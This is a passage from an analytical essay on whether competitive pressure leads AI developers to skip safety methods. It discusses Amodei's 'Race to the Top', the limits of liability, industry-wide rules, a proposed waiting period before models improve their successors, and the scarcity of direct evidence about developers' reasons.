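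Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way safety can benefit a developer. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the press, and calls the whole process a "Race to the Top".

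This account comes from the head of a company that benefits if people believe it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likes the idea but points out that applicants may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters in recruiting. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against the company's own interests.

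### Liability and rules for everyone

Liability reduces the advantage of dropping a safe method by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a method costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of harm on average, so it is worth having. A developer who expects to pay for all the harm will adopt it, but one who expects to pay for less than half will save money by dropping it.

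Courts may fall short of that half because victims cannot prove who was at fault, or because the damage exceeds what the company owns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that a swarm of badly aligned AI agents might soon be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least three years of Anthropic's revenue at its July 2026 rate. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs the owners nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to be more careful. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but agree that it is not enough without regulation.

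A rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only careful one. If all companies have to use a method that adds 10% to their costs, none loses customers to a rival that saves money by skipping it. Customers pay more or the companies earn less, but neither gives companies a reason to prefer an unsafe method. This is why Leike limited the warning about competitive markets to those where nobody enforces common standards.

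Amodei has proposed that American law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own experiment is a 14-day version of the same rule. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, much more than Anthropic's experiment could. But the law would not bind developers in other countries, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

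The rate at which compute requirements fall gives a rough idea of how large an alignment tax such a lead could cover. At 13-fold a year, they fall by a factor of 3.6 in six months. A national rule that raised compute requirements by 10%, or even doubled them, would use up only part of a six-month lead, while one that multiplied them by 100 would cause a delay several times as long as the lead. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, longer than any such lead, and therefore considers an agreement with China likely to be necessary.

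Even without such a rule, competitors sometimes give up an ability for safety, as Moonshot did when it filtered cyberattack material out of its model's training data.

### What developers say about their reasons

No published survey or interview study seems to have asked developers why they turned down a safe method, which would be the most direct test of the argument. The closest large body of testimony is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

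The signatories have inside knowledge of the companies, and there are enough of them that the pressure is hard to dismiss as an outsider's theory. But they chose to sign, so they may not be typical. The statement is also about the overall speed of AI development, and it gives no example of a company that rejected a particular training method because a rival might not use it.

Anthropic has said it is reluctant to pause alone because a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (company statement quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This is a reason against a complete pause, and we can't tell from it how the company would weigh a method that took two weeks longer or cost 10% more.

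The public cases cannot establish whether cost drives developers away from safe methods. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without a lead, or what would have happened to Cruise if its cars had learned more cautiously. Companies also differ from their rivals in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of cost. Outsiders see only the decisions that a company announces or that an accident exposes. A developer that drops a safe method to save time has no reason to announce it, so the known cases probably overrepresent caution.

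Technical reports sometimes give reasons for choosing a method. Saving computation was one reason for preferring PPO to methods with an improvement guarantee, and for dropping the KL penalty. But a developer with no competitors would also want to save computation, so these reports don't show that competition drove the choices.
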